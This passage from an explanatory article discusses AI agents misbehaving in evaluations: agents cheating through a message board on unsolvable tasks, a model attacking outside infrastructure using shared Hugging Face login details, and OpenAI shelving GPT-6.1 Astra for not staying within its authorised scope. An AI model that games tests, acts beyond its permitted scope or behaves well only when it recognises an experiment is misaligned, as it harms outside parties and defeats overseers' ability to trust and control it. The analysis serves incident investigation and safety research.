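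OpenAI's records provide some evidence on the effect of impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to take part. Both patterns suggest that agents usually turned to cheating after honest methods had failed. But nobody had assigned these conditions to test motives, and agents on impossible tasks also had more time to find the message board because they could not finish.

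OpenAI also tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, though OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary. The experiment changed the instructions and the software together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. OpenAI had shut down the internal research model on 25 July, so the experiment may have used a different one.

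The reduction also does not mean that the original attack was a mistake, because many agents knew they were out of bounds without the extra instructions. The new instructions may have led the model to give the limits more weight, which is useful but does not show that it had been unaware of them.

A 100-fold reduction may also be too small when many agents can share what they find. Suppose 10% of agents would attack outside systems under the original conditions and 0.1% under the new ones. Among 20,000 agents, 20 would still attack. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details, and hundreds of others joined in the next day.

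On 3 August, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong proposed evaluating the internal model itself, which would be the most direct way to study its motives. But METR could not question the model. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a system that has just attacked another company, but it prevents the experiments that could best explain the attack. Experiments on a related model would be safer, but that model might have different habits because it was trained differently. A model might also behave well only because it recognised the experiment.

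In late July, shortly before its work at OpenAI began, METR asked companies to investigate serious incidents systematically, including which motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. According to The Decoder, METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. Its own work at OpenAI did not cover the model's training, so the only detailed account of the training comes from OpenAI itself.

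### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer may have to act before anyone knows why a model misbehaved. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters relayed the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* and said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests.

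This decision reflects the distinction that Christiano and Brockman drew in 2016. OpenAI had a capable model and held it back because it did not reliably do what people wanted. Jensen Huang's argument would suggest that this could also be seen as ordinary quality control, since customers do not want an agent that meddles with systems outside its task. But unlike a lack of skill, this fault may do more damage as a model becomes more capable.

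"Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope" describes the model's behaviour but not the cause. The model may have misunderstood its limits, as Claude did when Anthropic told it that everything around it was simulated. In that case, clearer instructions and stricter technical permissions could solve much of the problem. If the model understood its limits and ignored them, as many of the Hugging Face agents did, OpenAI would also have to change how it trains the model. OpenAI could delay the release without knowing the cause, because a delay protects customers either way, but it needs to know the cause to decide what to fix before releasing a similar model.

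OpenAI has evidently continued the series, since AISI has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's published result for that model is about its ability to take over a simulated network, which gives little evidence of whether it keeps to its authorised scope.

Shelving a release also doesn't prevent accidents during development. The Hugging Face attack, the three breaches in Anthropic's tests and the Medicare breach all happened while developers were evaluating their models, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for public release.
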